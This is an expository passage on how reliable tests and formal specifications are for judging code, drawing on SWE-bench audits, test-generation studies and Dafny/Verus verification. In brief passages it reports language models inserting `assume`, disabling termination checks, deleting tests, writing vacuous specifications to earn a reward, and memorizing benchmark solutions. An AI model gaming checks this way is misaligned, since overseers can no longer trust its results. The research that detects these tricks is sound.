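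Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, measured how a fault in code affects the tests that models write for it. They used 318 Java methods with 233 real bugs, for which both the faulty and the repaired code exist. Eleven models, some run both with and without extended reasoning, wrote tests for each method, and every test was run on both versions. A test that passes only on the faulty version encodes the faulty behavior as the expected result, while one that passes only on the repaired version exposes the fault.

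One Java method should check whether two pieces of text have the same contents, even if they are stored as different types of object. The faulty version returns false when "abc" is stored as two different types. A model given this version wrote a test requiring false, which matches the code's actual behavior but not the expected behavior.

The next table gives the average results for different prompts. A docstring is a short description of what a method does, and here the same model wrote it from the faulty code. The last column, calculated from the average counts, shows what share of the tests that pass on only one of the two versions pass on the faulty one.

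| What the model saw | Tests asserting the fault | Tests exposing the fault | Share siding with the fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty code | 3.84% | 2.98% | 57% |
| Faulty code and docstring | 3.80% | 3.17% | 55% |
| Neither code nor docstring | 1.62% | 2.52% | 40% |
| Docstring only | 2.69% | 4.50% | 38% |
| Repaired code | 0.46% | 8.51% | 5% |

Most tests did not distinguish the faulty version from the correct one. But when a model had seen the faulty code and its test did distinguish them, the test was more likely to pass the faulty version and fail the correct one than the reverse. Hiding the code helped even without a docstring, because the model still had the method's name, its parameters and the surrounding class. Models shown the faulty code exposed the bug in about 45 of the 318 methods on average. The number rose to 55 with neither code nor docstring and to 73 with the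 docstring alone.

Reasoning models asserted the fault in 4.6% of tests, compared with 2.9% for the other models. Models that wrote many good tests from repaired code also tended to write many misled ones from faulty code, plausibly because they follow the code more accurately, whether it is right or wrong. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones. The labels also treat the repaired code as correct, although it may contain other faults.

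An earlier study by Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, found that tests written from incorrect real-world code were 47% worse at detecting bugs. Zhao and colleagues argue that the study's measure of how far models were misled was too broad, because it counted every test that passes on the faulty code. In their own data, about 94% of such tests also pass on the repaired code and are good tests.

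Konstantinou and colleagues asked models to judge assertions rather than write them. Each assertion was correct for the original code, which came from 24 Java projects. The models saw it next to either that code or a *mutant*, a copy with a small deliberate change. The right verdict was "correct" in both cases, since the change did not affect what the program was supposed to do. GPT-5-mini, added in a later version of the paper, accepted 92% of the assertions next to the original code but only 65% next to a mutant. The other models also accepted fewer next to mutants, and GPT-4o-mini still did so when warned that the code might be buggy.

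This result may instead reflect the wording of the prompt, which asked whether the assertion was "correct". A model could take that to mean that the test would pass on the code shown, and if that code was a mutant, "no" would often be the right answer. EvoSuite had also generated these assertions from the original code, so the expected behavior in this experiment was simply what that code did. The study by Zhao and colleagues avoids the ambiguous question by running the tests that models write.

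Names were important evidence of intention. In a separate experiment on developer-written tests, Konstantinou and colleagues replaced the names of tests and variables with meaningless ones such as "test0". This lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 62.5% to 47.1% when the model also saw the whole class and its documentation.

Another option is to give the model a written requirement instead of the code. Ma and Eisty (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, tried this on ten Java bugs with five models. Four of the models produced oracles that agreed more with the requirement than with the implementation, but only by about 2 to 3 percentage points. The sample was tiny, and the researchers wrote the requirements themselves after looking at how developers had fixed the bugs. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), tests written by language models detected 69% of 29 real Python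 bugs, while existing human-written tests detected 17.2%. However, the models received information relevant to each bug, whereas the human tests were general-purpose. In a dispute over whether a bug exists, nobody may have that information yet.

### What a failing test establishes

In *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, Cem Kaner argues that no tool can reliably determine whether a program has passed a test. He defines an oracle as a tool that *helps* a tester decide, and calls it a heuristic, a rule that is useful but sometimes wrong. He relies partly on Doug Hoffman, who argued in 1998 that tests will inevitably pass some faulty programs and fail some working ones, because nobody can fully specify the state of a system before and after a test. A program that takes ten hours to add 2 and 2 passes a test that checks only for 4. A test that expects a printed page within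 a minute fails if another computer has just sent the printer a long document, even though the printer is working properly.

In a debate about code, a failing test shows only that the program's output differs from the oracle's expected output on one input. The program may be wrong, the expected output may be wrong, or the program may never have been required to handle that input. Rerunning the test doesn't distinguish these cases, so the judge needs to know where the expected output came from. If a tool recorded it from the disputed program, a pass is no evidence that the program is right, and a later failure shows only that the behavior has changed. If a language model wrote the expected output after reading the program, that output may reproduce the program's fault. This is a particular risk when the proposer supplies both the program and its tests.

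The critic can avoid these problems by deriving the expected output from something both sides accept. Once they agree that the task asks for the leftmost match, for example, the right output for k = 20 follows from the array, and a test that fails because the program returned 2 settles the dispute.

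## Test suites that accept wrong code or reject right code

Passing tests are harder to interpret than a failing test, because they are evidence that a program is correct only to the extent that an incorrect program would have failed some of them.

### What a run of passing tests shows

Suppose a program gives wrong outputs on a fraction $p$ of inputs, and a tester draws $n$ inputs at random, each independently of the others. A single test passes with probability $1-p$, so all of them pass with probability

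$$(1-p)^n.$$

A program that errs on one input in a hundred will pass 100 independent random tests with probability $(1 - 0.01)^{100}$, or about 0.37. The tester needs 299 tests to bring this probability below 5%, and 2,995 if the program errs on one input in a thousand.

The calculation assumes that the oracle detects every wrong output. If it detects only a share $d$ of them, the probability that all $n$ tests miss the fault becomes $(1-dp)^n$. With $d = 0.5$, 100 tests miss the 1% fault about 61% of the time. An oracle that checks only whether the returned position holds k never detects the fault in the defective search, so $d$ is 0 and extra tests don't help.

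The value of $p$ also depends on how the tester draws the inputs. Suppose the tester fills arrays of five elements with random whole numbers from 1 to a million, sorts them and searches for one of the elements. At most about one array in 100,000 contains a repeat, so 299 tests have at most a 0.3% chance of exposing the defective search. If the numbers run only from 1 to 4, every array contains a repeat, and 20 tests expose the fault more than 98% of the time.

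An adversarial proposer who knows the tests in advance can write a program that stores their answers and passes with certainty, whatever $p$ is. A proposer who knows only how the tester draws inputs can make the program fail on one value of $k$ out of $2^{64}$, which random testing will almost never hit. Tests drawn after the program is final still support a claim about how often it errs on inputs drawn the same way, but they don't protect against someone who later supplies the rare input on purpose.

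Selection can have a similar effect without any bad intent. Suppose an AI system writes 100 wrong programs, each with $p = 0.01$ and faults in unrelated places, and a developer keeps any that pass the same 299 random tests. The chance that at least one passes is over 99%.

A critic who has read the program can aim a test at the suspected fault. If one such test exposes the fault in 60% of faulty programs, a tester would need about 91 random tests to do as well against a fault that 1% of inputs trigger, and many more against a rarer one. But a critic's success rate is harder to establish than the number of tests.

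### Suites that accept wrong patches

EvalPlus, from 2023, was an early demonstration that benchmark tests were too weak. It gave HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, about 80 times as many tests. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes EvalPlus's method as changing existing inputs according to their type, for example by removing or repeating a random item in a list. Repeating 20 in the array [10, 20, 30] would give [10, 20, 20, 30], on which the defective search returns 2 for k = 20 instead of 1.

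More recent work concerns SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 tasks in which AI systems repair code from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, the system receives an *issue* (a user's report of a bug or request for a feature) and the code as it was before developers resolved it. The system has to write a *patch*, a set of changes to the code, without seeing the tests. Some of the tests fail on the old code and should pass after the repair, while others already pass and should still pass afterwards. The tests come from the pull request (a proposed change to a project) that originally resolved the issue, and the developer's solution serves as the *reference patch*.

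Many of the original SWE-bench tasks had unsuitable tests or vague descriptions. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three engineers assigned to each, and kept 500. The studies below all examine these 500 tasks, so the weaknesses they report remained after human review.

Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o choose where to add new tests in each project and write them. They ran the new tests on the code with the reference patch and again with an AI-written patch that had passed the original tests. If the results differed, two of the researchers read the test and both patches to decide whether the original tests were inadequate. In one task, a function that fits a curve to data had to handle missing values in x and y. The original test used only data with values missing from both. One AI-written patch handled this case but raised an error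 when only x had a missing value.

UTBoost found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with insufficient tests. On these tasks, its new tests rejected 92 of the 584 patches that had passed (15.7%). It found ten more such tasks in another subset, SWE-bench Lite. Its total of 345 wrongly passed patches in the two subsets also includes errors that can occur even when the tests are good. SWE-bench reads test results from a log, and its software sometimes mistook a line such as "Regression for #9362" for the name of a test. Correcting this exposed 79 wrongly passed patches in SWE-bench Verified.

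In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined 877 passing patches from three AI tools. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed because they had broken something that the developers already had a test for.

The researchers then looked for differences that no existing test covered. Their tool, PatchDiff, finds functions that use the changed code and asks a language model for tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other. It found such a test for 29.6% of the patches. A difference from the reference patch does not prove that a patch is wrong, so the researchers inspected a sample of 77:

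| Verdict | Patches |
| --- | --- |
| Wrong | 22 |
| Right | 4 |
| Impossible to determine from the issue and the project | 51 |

One of the wrong patches was for a mathematics library that rejected ordinary points in the plane, with an error about imaginary coordinates, when users switched off automatic simplification. The reference patch corrected the check for imaginary coordinates. The AI-written patch turned the check off in that mode. This removed the error but also made the library accept points that did have imaginary coordinates, a case the benchmark's tests did not cover.

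From the sample, Wang and colleagues estimate that 11.0% of all passing patches are wrong, which inflates the tools' success rates by 6.4 percentage points (6.2 in the abstract). The estimate counts none of the 51 undetermined patches as wrong; counting all of them would raise it to about 31%. Most of this range comes from gaps in the issue descriptions, so better tests alone could not narrow it.

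*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these studies and shares a lead researcher with UTBoost. Its method has two stages. In the first, GPT-5 writes tests from the issue, the reference patch and the existing tests. It also generalizes tests tied to incidental details of the reference patch, such as the exact wording of an error message. A program then identifies the lines of code that affect the changed lines or depend on them, and GPT-5 writes tests for any of these lines that no test has run yet.

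However, a test can run a faulty line without revealing the fault. The searches for 10, 24 and 30 in the example array run every line of the defective search, and all three pass. In the second stage, GPT-5 therefore writes mutants of the reference patch that are subtly wrong but pass the original tests. If the reference patch were a correct leftmost search, the defective search could be such a mutant. Language models vote three times on whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves like the reference patch. If a mutant behaves differently and still passes, the suite is too weak, and GPT-5 writes a test that rejects the mutant. If a mutant behaves the same and fails, some test is too strong, and GPT-5 loosens it.

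The researchers applied the enlarged suites to 11,041 passing patches from the 30 best systems on the benchmark's leaderboard. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%), spread over 251 of the 500 tasks. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. To see what each stage contributed, the team also counted the tasks on which partial versions of the suites rejected at least one passing patch:

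| Tests added | Tasks affected | Average fall in score (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First set of generated tests | 190 | 10.3 |
| Plus tests for lines not yet run | 198 | 11.3 |
| Plus tests aimed at mutants | 251 | 14.6 |

Tests for unexecuted lines added little, but the mutants led to a clear further gain. The team also read 100 of the rejected patches and classified 47 as having wrong logic and 35 as incomplete repairs.

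The reported share of wrong patches may still be an overestimate, because the new tests treat the reference patch as the standard. In the team's main example, a database tool passes a password to another program, which accepts only text. The reference patch converts the password to text first. The original test used a text password, and 25 patches without the conversion passed it. Those patches fail the new test, which uses a password that is not text. But the paper's summary of the issue does not mention such passwords, so a proposer could argue that they are not valid inputs.

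The three studies' percentages describe different things, and only the third covers passing patches from the whole leaderboard's top 30:

| Study | Passing patches examined | Judged wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UTBoost | 584, all on tasks with tests known to be weak | 15.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | 877 from three tools | about 11%, estimated from a sample |
| SWE-ABS | 11,041 from 30 systems | 19.8% |

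Harder tasks do not necessarily have stronger tests. On a sample of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark, the SWE-ABS method lowered scores by 16.5 points on average, slightly more than on SWE-bench Verified.

### Suites that reject right patches

A suite can also make AI systems look worse than they are. In February 2026, OpenAI published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, an audit of a benchmark it had helped create. The audit covered the 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported.

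The reviewers found serious defects in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details, and OpenAI calls such tests "narrow". One of these tasks was to make a tool that draws diagrams of programs read Python's type annotations. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a patch that does the same job with a differently named function fails before the tests run.

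In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the description did not request, which OpenAI calls "wide" tests. One task describes a missing solution to an equation, but its tests come from a pull request that resolved three issues. Models often fixed the fault described but failed because they did not fix the other two. Narrow and wide tests, as OpenAI uses the terms, are both too strong, whereas the UTBoost paper uses "narrow" for tests that cover too few cases and are therefore too weak.

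The 59.4% figure comes from a sample of tasks that a strong model often failed. Tests that reject right patches are one reason for such failures, so the figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found about 82 defective tasks, or 16% of the 500, and there may be more outside the sample. Epoch AI, a research institute, has estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks are flawed, though its page on the benchmark is now labeled "Flawed".

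Some models passed tests that a correct patch would normally fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description does not call for. The model's reasoning mentions that Django, the software being patched, may have added this parameter around version 4.1. Its training data evidently included the later code or its documentation. OpenAI also found that the GPT, Claude and Gemini models it probed could reproduce some reference patches or task descriptions. On tasks like the `edit_only` one, a pass may mean that the model memorized the solution, and a correct patch written without that knowledge would fail.

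OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later in 2026 it audited that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task inside its codebase, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

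The defects included tests that require unstated details, descriptions that omit requirements the tests enforce, and misleading descriptions. Some test suites were also too weak to reject incomplete repairs. The two reviews disagreed most about these weak suites, which engineers considered the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and agents in 4.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag, so some of those may also be broken.

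OpenAI conducted both audits itself, and no outside body has confirmed the counts. It has an interest in the result, because tests that reject right patches lower its models' scores. But in the first audit OpenAI criticized a benchmark it had curated, and the second led it to withdraw its own recommendation. Some outside evidence supports the audits' findings. In *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a user of the LessWrong forum reports auditing every task and finding 15% to 24% unsolvable because of ambiguity or overly specific tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark. Some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

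### Measuring both errors with labeled programs

The studies of SWE-bench look either for wrong patches that pass or for right patches that fail. With a large collection of programs already labeled right or wrong, a tester can measure both errors together:

$$\text{true positive rate} = \frac{\text{right programs accepted}}{\text{all right programs}}, \qquad \text{true negative rate} = \frac{\text{wrong programs rejected}}{\text{all wrong programs}}.$$

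A test suite that is too strong rejects correct code, so it has a low true positive rate. One that is too weak accepts incorrect code, so it has a low true negative rate. Judging a suite requires both rates, since a suite that accepts everything has a perfect true positive rate.

CodeContests+, the collection that Elasky and colleagues used in their debate experiments, measured its tests this way. The older CodeContests collection got many of its tests by randomly altering existing inputs. An altered input can violate a constraint stated in the problem, so a correct program may fail on it. In the search task, for example, swapping two elements can leave the array unsorted.

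For CodeContests+, AI agents wrote a generator that produces test inputs for each problem and a validator that discards inputs outside the problem's stated limits. When a problem has several right answers, such as a search for any match, a program called a checker tests whether the output is acceptable instead of comparing it with a single stored answer.

The team ran the tests on 1.72 million contest submissions that already had verdicts. The new tests agreed with the verdicts more often than the old ones did and had a notably higher true positive rate, so the repair removed many false alarms. However, the verdicts come from the contest websites' own tests, so a wrong program that passed those tests still counted as right.

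### Tests compared with maintainers' decisions

Most software has no such labels, and a project's maintainers decide which changes to merge. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the research organization METR asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written patches, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the human reference patches, all merged years earlier. They did not know whether a person or an AI system had written each patch.

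The maintainers accepted only 68% of the reference patches, so METR treated this as the highest rate it could expect a system to reach. A system whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still 24 points lower on average than the test scores. METR concludes that about half of the patches that passed the tests would not be merged.

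Maintainers could reject a patch because it did not resolve the issue, because it broke other code, or because of its style and quality. A patch rejected for style or quality can behave exactly as intended, so the finding does not mean that half of these patches give wrong outputs. Unlike in ordinary work, the AI systems could not revise their patches after criticism, and the maintainers could not run the projects' automatic checks. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and METR cautions that later models might do better.

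The 31 failing patches, which covered 27 issues, provide a small test of the opposite error. The tests had rejected a patch that the maintainers considered valid on only one issue. OpenAI's audit, which seems to conflict with this result, measured something different. It counted tasks whose tests could reject right patches, and it selected them from tasks that o3 found difficult. METR counted right patches that the tests had actually rejected, and many of the failing patches from its older models may have been wrong. With only 27 issues, the result is also compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

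Maintainers are not a reliable oracle either. If they decline about a third of the changes that their own projects once merged, a single decision is weak evidence about a patch. An actual merge is weak evidence too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged patches that AI agents wrote to make software faster. On the main workload, nine of them either made no significant improvement or slowed the software down. In 14 of the 30, generated tests also revealed a change in behavior that the patch description did not mention. Most of the tests merged with the patches also passed on the old code, so they could not show that the patches had achieved anything.

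A refusal to merge is similarly ambiguous. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) analyzed 8,106 pull requests in which AI agents tried to fix faults. Many of the unmerged ones had failing tests or incomplete repairs, but others stayed unmerged because of workflow or timing. Anyone judging whether the code was correct therefore needs the maintainer's reason as well as the decision. The reason might be a claim that a machine can check, such as "This raises an error when only x has a missing value," or an objection separate from correctness, such as "this does not follow our conventions."

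### Whether more tests would solve the problem

A weak suite can be fixed by adding tests until wrong programs can no longer pass, as long as the expected outputs are right. In the curve-fitting task, the requirement to handle missing values already covered the case that the original test left out, and one more test was enough to check it.

Adding tests makes a suite less likely to accept wrong programs, but it can also make the suite more likely to reject right ones. Each added test needs an oracle, and if the expected output is wrong, the test rejects right programs. Suppose each added test has a 1% chance of rejecting a particular right program, independently of the others. The program then passes 100 added tests with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. A program that errs on 1% of inputs has the same chance of passing 100 random tests with correct expected outputs.

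SWE-ABS shows how hard this is to avoid. One step in its method makes tests less dependent on the reference patch, and another loosens tests that reject equivalent mutants. Even so, when the researchers inspected all 500 tasks by hand, they found 53 in which the added tests still required something specific to the reference patch. They corrected these tests before calculating their main results. Without those 53 tasks, the new tests would have rejected 1,683 patches, or 15.2%, instead of 19.8%. About a quarter of the rejections therefore depend on the corrections, although the direction of the result does not.

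Wang and colleagues had the same difficulty with their generated tests. They judged four patches correct even though these differed from the reference patch. Two of the four had failed tests that used invalid inputs. The other two differed only because the reference patch included changes unrelated to the issue.

All three methods also need a reference patch, and in a debate about newly written code there may be no accepted solution to use as one. Without it, a critic can defend the expected output of one well-chosen test, but can hardly do so for thousands of generated tests.

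Sometimes the description does not determine an expected output. One of the 51 patches that Wang and colleagues could not classify concerns the plotting library Matplotlib, which raised an error when users tried to save certain figures to a file, because the canvas, the object a figure is drawn on, could not be saved. The AI-written patch leaves the canvas out, and it is still missing when the figure is loaded again, whereas the reference patch makes it available after loading. The only requirement in the issue is that the error go away. A tester could easily write a test that requires the canvas to be there, but until someone decides whether users are entitled to expect it, a failure would not show that the patch is wrong.

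## What a proof settles, and how a formal specification is tested

If a proposer writes a program that fails on only one of the $2^{64}$ values of k, the program will pass almost any random test. This does not work against a verifier, because a proof must cover every input that the precondition admits. But the proof only shows that the program meets its specification, so someone still has to check whether the specification is right. Researchers have developed several ways to test specifications, similar to the ways of testing programs.

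### How Dafny and Verus check a program

In both Dafny and Verus, a programmer writes the precondition after the keyword `requires` and the postcondition after `ensures`. Agarwal and colleagues give a verified Verus program for leftmost search. In Dafny, the same program would look roughly like this:

```
method Search(a: array<int>, k: int) returns (pos: int)
  requires forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < a.Length ==> a[i] <= a[j]
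  ensures pos == -1 ==> forall j :: 0 <= j < a.Length ==> a[j] != k
  ensures pos != -1 ==> 0 <= pos < a.Length && a[pos] == k
  ensures pos != -1 ==> forall j :: 0 <= j < pos ==> a[j] != k
{
  var low := 0;
  var high := a.Length;
  while low < high
    invariant 0 <= low <= high
    invariant high <= a.Length
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < low ==> a[j] < k
    invariant forall j :: high <= j < a.Length ==> a[j] >= k
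  {
    var mid := (low + high) / 2;
    if a[mid] < k { low := mid + 1; } else { high := mid; }
  }
  if low < a.Length && a[low] == k { return low; }
  return -1;
}
```

Under the `ensures` clauses, a result of -1 means that k is absent. Any other result must be the first position that holds k. Unlike the defective search, this program keeps searching after it finds k. On the example array [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] with k = 20, it inspects positions 2, 1 and 0 and returns 1.

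The `invariant` lines have no effect when the program runs. They are there for the proof, because the verifier does not know in advance how often the loop will repeat. The tool turns the program and its annotations into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, an *SMT solver*, which searches for values that make a formula true. To prove a claim, the tool asks Z3 for values that would make the claim false. If Z3 shows that there are none, the claim holds in every case. For this program, the main claims are:

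- The invariants hold before the first pass. At that point low is 0 and high is the length of the array, so there are no positions before low or from high onwards.
- Each pass preserves them. If a[mid] is at least k, so is everything after it, since the array is sorted, and high can move down to mid.
- When the loop ends, they imply the postcondition. Now low equals high, so every element before low is smaller than k and every element from low onwards is at least k. If k occurs at all, the leftmost match is at low.

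Dafny also proves that the program terminates. If the defective search had these `ensures` clauses, verification would fail where the search returns `mid`, because nothing rules out an earlier match.

A failed proof doesn't show that a program is wrong, because the proof may merely be incomplete. Of the 110 Dafny programs used in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (Faria, Trigo and colleagues, 2026), 56% needed additions such as intermediate assertions or lemmas (small auxiliary theorems) before Dafny could verify them. A proposer whose program fails to verify can therefore reasonably ask for another attempt with more proof steps.

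Adding steps to a proof does not normally make a false claim pass, because the verifier checks those steps too. The exceptions are constructs such as `assume`, which makes Dafny accept a statement without proof. Faria and colleagues added safeguards against language models that insert `assume`, switch off the termination check or delete tests. A judge who relies on verifier acceptance needs similar safeguards, and a simple program can search the submission for most of these tricks.

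When one method calls another, Dafny verifies the caller using only the called method's contract, not its body. A weak contract can therefore prevent a caller from being verified. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a method that returns the largest element of an array, but whose contract guarantees only that the result is at least as large as every element. Dafny cannot verify a caller that needs the result to be in the array, even though it always is.

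### A specification that any program satisfies

The clause `ensures true` is an obvious example of a vacuous specification, but a vacuous precondition can be harder to notice. Suppose someone wants to require a non-empty array in strictly increasing order and writes:

```
requires a.Length > 0
requires forall i, j ::
  0 <= i < a.Length && 0 <= j < a.Length ==> a[i] < a[j]
```

The author forgot to require that i be smaller than j, so the second clause also compares each element with itself. It therefore requires a[0] < a[0], which is impossible. Since no array satisfies both clauses, every program meets the specification regardless of the postcondition, even a program that always returns 7.

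One way to look for this fault is to add `assert false` at the end of the code. If Dafny can prove it, the assumptions contradict each other. In *DafnyCert*, Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) include this check in their tool but warn that it can miss a vacuous precondition, because the solver does not find every contradiction.

### Four faulty specifications of leftmost search

Most faulty specifications are not vacuous. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the possible faults with four specifications of leftmost search, each of which has a different one:

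| Fault | What the specification requires | Case that exposes it | Right verdict | Actual verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Precondition too strong | The array is strictly increasing | Input [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], k = 20 | accept | reject |
| Precondition too weak | The array has the stated length | Input [3, 2, 3], k = 2 | reject | accept |
| Postcondition too strong | The output is a position that holds k | Example array, k = 24, output -1 | accept | reject |
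| Postcondition too weak | The output is -1 if k is absent, otherwise any position that holds k | Example array, k = 20, output 3 | reject | accept |

An ordinary test consists of a valid input and a correct output. Running a specification on such tests can show that it is too strong, meaning that it rejects a valid input or a correct output. To show that it is too weak, a tester also needs invalid inputs and wrong outputs, which ordinary test suites seldom contain.

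### Running a specification on labeled cases

Verus-SpecGym collects all four kinds of case. It contains 581 tasks based on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website. For each task, an AI agent reads the problem in ordinary English and writes a precondition and a postcondition in Verus. The evaluator then checks whether these conditions accept and reject the right cases.

A Verus specification is a logical statement that can't be run directly, so the evaluator first tries to prove with Verus that the specification accepts a test case, or that it rejects it. If neither proof succeeds, the evaluator translates the specification into ordinary Rust code and runs it. For example, a condition on every position in an array becomes a loop over the positions.

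The official contest tests supply valid inputs and right outputs. The invalid inputs and wrong outputs come mainly from *hacks*. In a Codeforces hack, one participant submits an input intended to break another participant's program, which has already passed the official tests. Agarwal and colleagues sort the results as follows:

- If the website rejects the input as invalid, the precondition should reject it.
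- If the input is valid, the precondition should accept it. The website also checks what the attacked program returned. The postcondition should accept this output if it is right and reject it if it is wrong.

The wrong outputs therefore come from mistakes in real programs. On average, a task has 80 valid inputs, 21 invalid inputs, 78 right outputs and 55 wrong outputs.

Each agent had 75 minutes and $2.50 per task. It could test its draft on three sample cases, all of them examples of right behavior. A specification counted as correct only if it passed every case, including the hidden ones. The last column below leaves out the invalid inputs and wrong outputs:

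| Model | Correct on all cases | Correct on valid inputs and right outputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 57.8% | 76.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 58.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.3% | 31.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.5% | 24.8% |

Ordinary tests, which check only correct behavior, would have overrated every model. About a quarter of the GPT-5.3-Codex specifications that passed those tests also accepted some incorrect behavior. The last three models in the table scored low mainly because they often wrote specifications that did not compile.

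One task asks for all the whole numbers from l to r to be paired up so that the two numbers in each pair have no common divisor greater than 1. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a postcondition that required only that the numbers in a pair not both be even. For the numbers 3 to 6, one hacked program returned the pairs (4, 5) and (3, 6). The specification accepted this output even though 3 divides both numbers in the second pair.

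In another task, the problem statement guarantees that at least n - 1 of the n given rectangles share a common point. Both GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro left this guarantee out of the precondition. Without it, even a correct program would fail to verify, because no such point exists for some of the inputs the precondition allows.

GPT-5.3-Codex could usually solve the problems it specified incorrectly, writing a correct Python program for 153 of those 187 problems (82%). Its results also varied between attempts. Over three attempts at every task, it wrote a correct specification at least once for 75.6% of the tasks but all three times for only 34.8%.

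#### Whether more cases would have found more faults

Agarwal and colleagues also calculated what smaller sets of cases would have found. Suppose one group contains $T$ cases and the specification passes $P$ of them. If the evaluator draws $m$ of the cases at random, it catches the fault with probability

$$1 - \binom{P}{m} \Big/ \binom{T}{m}.$$

If a specification wrongly accepts 5 of 55 wrong outputs, testing it on 10 of them chosen at random exposes the error with probability 0.65, and testing it on 25 exposes it with probability 0.96. In the benchmark, the models' scores fell steeply as the first cases were added and changed little after about 25 to 50 cases per group.

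This suggests that more cases of the same kinds would add little. Many faults could still remain, because the calculation counts only faults that at least one existing case exposes. If none of the hacks for a task includes a certain kind of input, a specification that is wrong only on such inputs passes however many cases are sampled.

#### An AI judge without test cases

The researchers also had GPT-5.3-Codex judge its own specifications. They gave it the problem, a few of the original tests and the specification, and asked whether the specification was correct. Of the 527 specifications that compiled, 191 failed at least one case, and the model approved 49 of these (26%). It also rejected 26 of the 336 that passed every case.

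The 49 approvals are clear mistakes, because each specification gives the wrong verdict on a concrete case. The 26 rejections are harder to interpret, because some may be false alarms and others may reflect real faults that none of the cases exposed. A different model might also be stricter than one judging its own work. Still, the result is a reason to ask a critic for a concrete case instead of a general opinion about whether a specification looks right.

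Few software projects could copy this method because they lack the resources Codeforces provides. Its problem setters write one program that recognizes invalid inputs and another that recognizes wrong outputs, and hundreds of participants then look for difficult inputs.

### Altering right outputs

Lahiri describes a way to manage without a collection of wrong outputs. It starts from a specification and a set of right input-output pairs. The specification should accept all of these pairs, and if it rejects one, it is too strong. To find out whether it is too weak, the tester changes the output in each pair and measures

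$$\frac{\text{altered pairs rejected}}{\text{all altered pairs}}.$$

The tester can do this before anyone has written the program.

The measure exposed a weakness in a Dafny specification that GPT-4 wrote and expert reviewers had labeled "strong". The task was to return the elements that two arrays have in common. The specification requires every element of the result to be in both arrays and forbids duplicates. For [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the right result is [2, 3]. If the tester changes this to [2, 3, 5] or [2, 2, 3], the specification rejects it. But it accepts [2] and even the empty list, because it doesn't require the result to include all the common elements. The repair is to change the first requirement so that an element is in the result exactly when it is in both arrays. Across the evaluation, the automated measures found three wrong labels and two specifications with copy-and-paste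 errors that the human reviewers had missed.

The result depends heavily on the correct input-output pairs the tester starts with. Suppose the tester checks the faulty specification that accepts any position that holds k, using the searches for 10, 24 and 30 in the example array. Each search has only one acceptable output, so the specification rejects every altered output. It therefore gets a perfect score on the same tests that failed to expose the defective program. If the tester adds the search for 20, the result also depends on the alteration, because the specification rejects 0 and 4 but accepts 2 and 3. Lahiri notes that the alterations should resemble the mistakes people and AI systems make in practice.

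An altered output can also be correct. If the task allows any match, changing 1 to 2 gives another right answer, and the specification should accept it. The measure is therefore a share rather than a pass or fail, and a score below 100% does not prove that a specification is too weak.

### Using rejected outputs to train a model

SpecRL uses this measure as a reward for training language models. The model receives a Dafny program without annotations and has to add a specification that Dafny can verify. Verification alone would be a poor reward, since a model could earn it by writing `ensures true`.

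To prepare the training data, Huang and colleagues had a language model propose inputs, ran the program on them and recorded the outputs. A language model then proposed a plausible wrong output for each case. For a program that returns the largest element of an array, or -1 if the array is empty, the cases include these:

| Input | Program's output | Altered output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 14 |
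| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 100 |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 3 |
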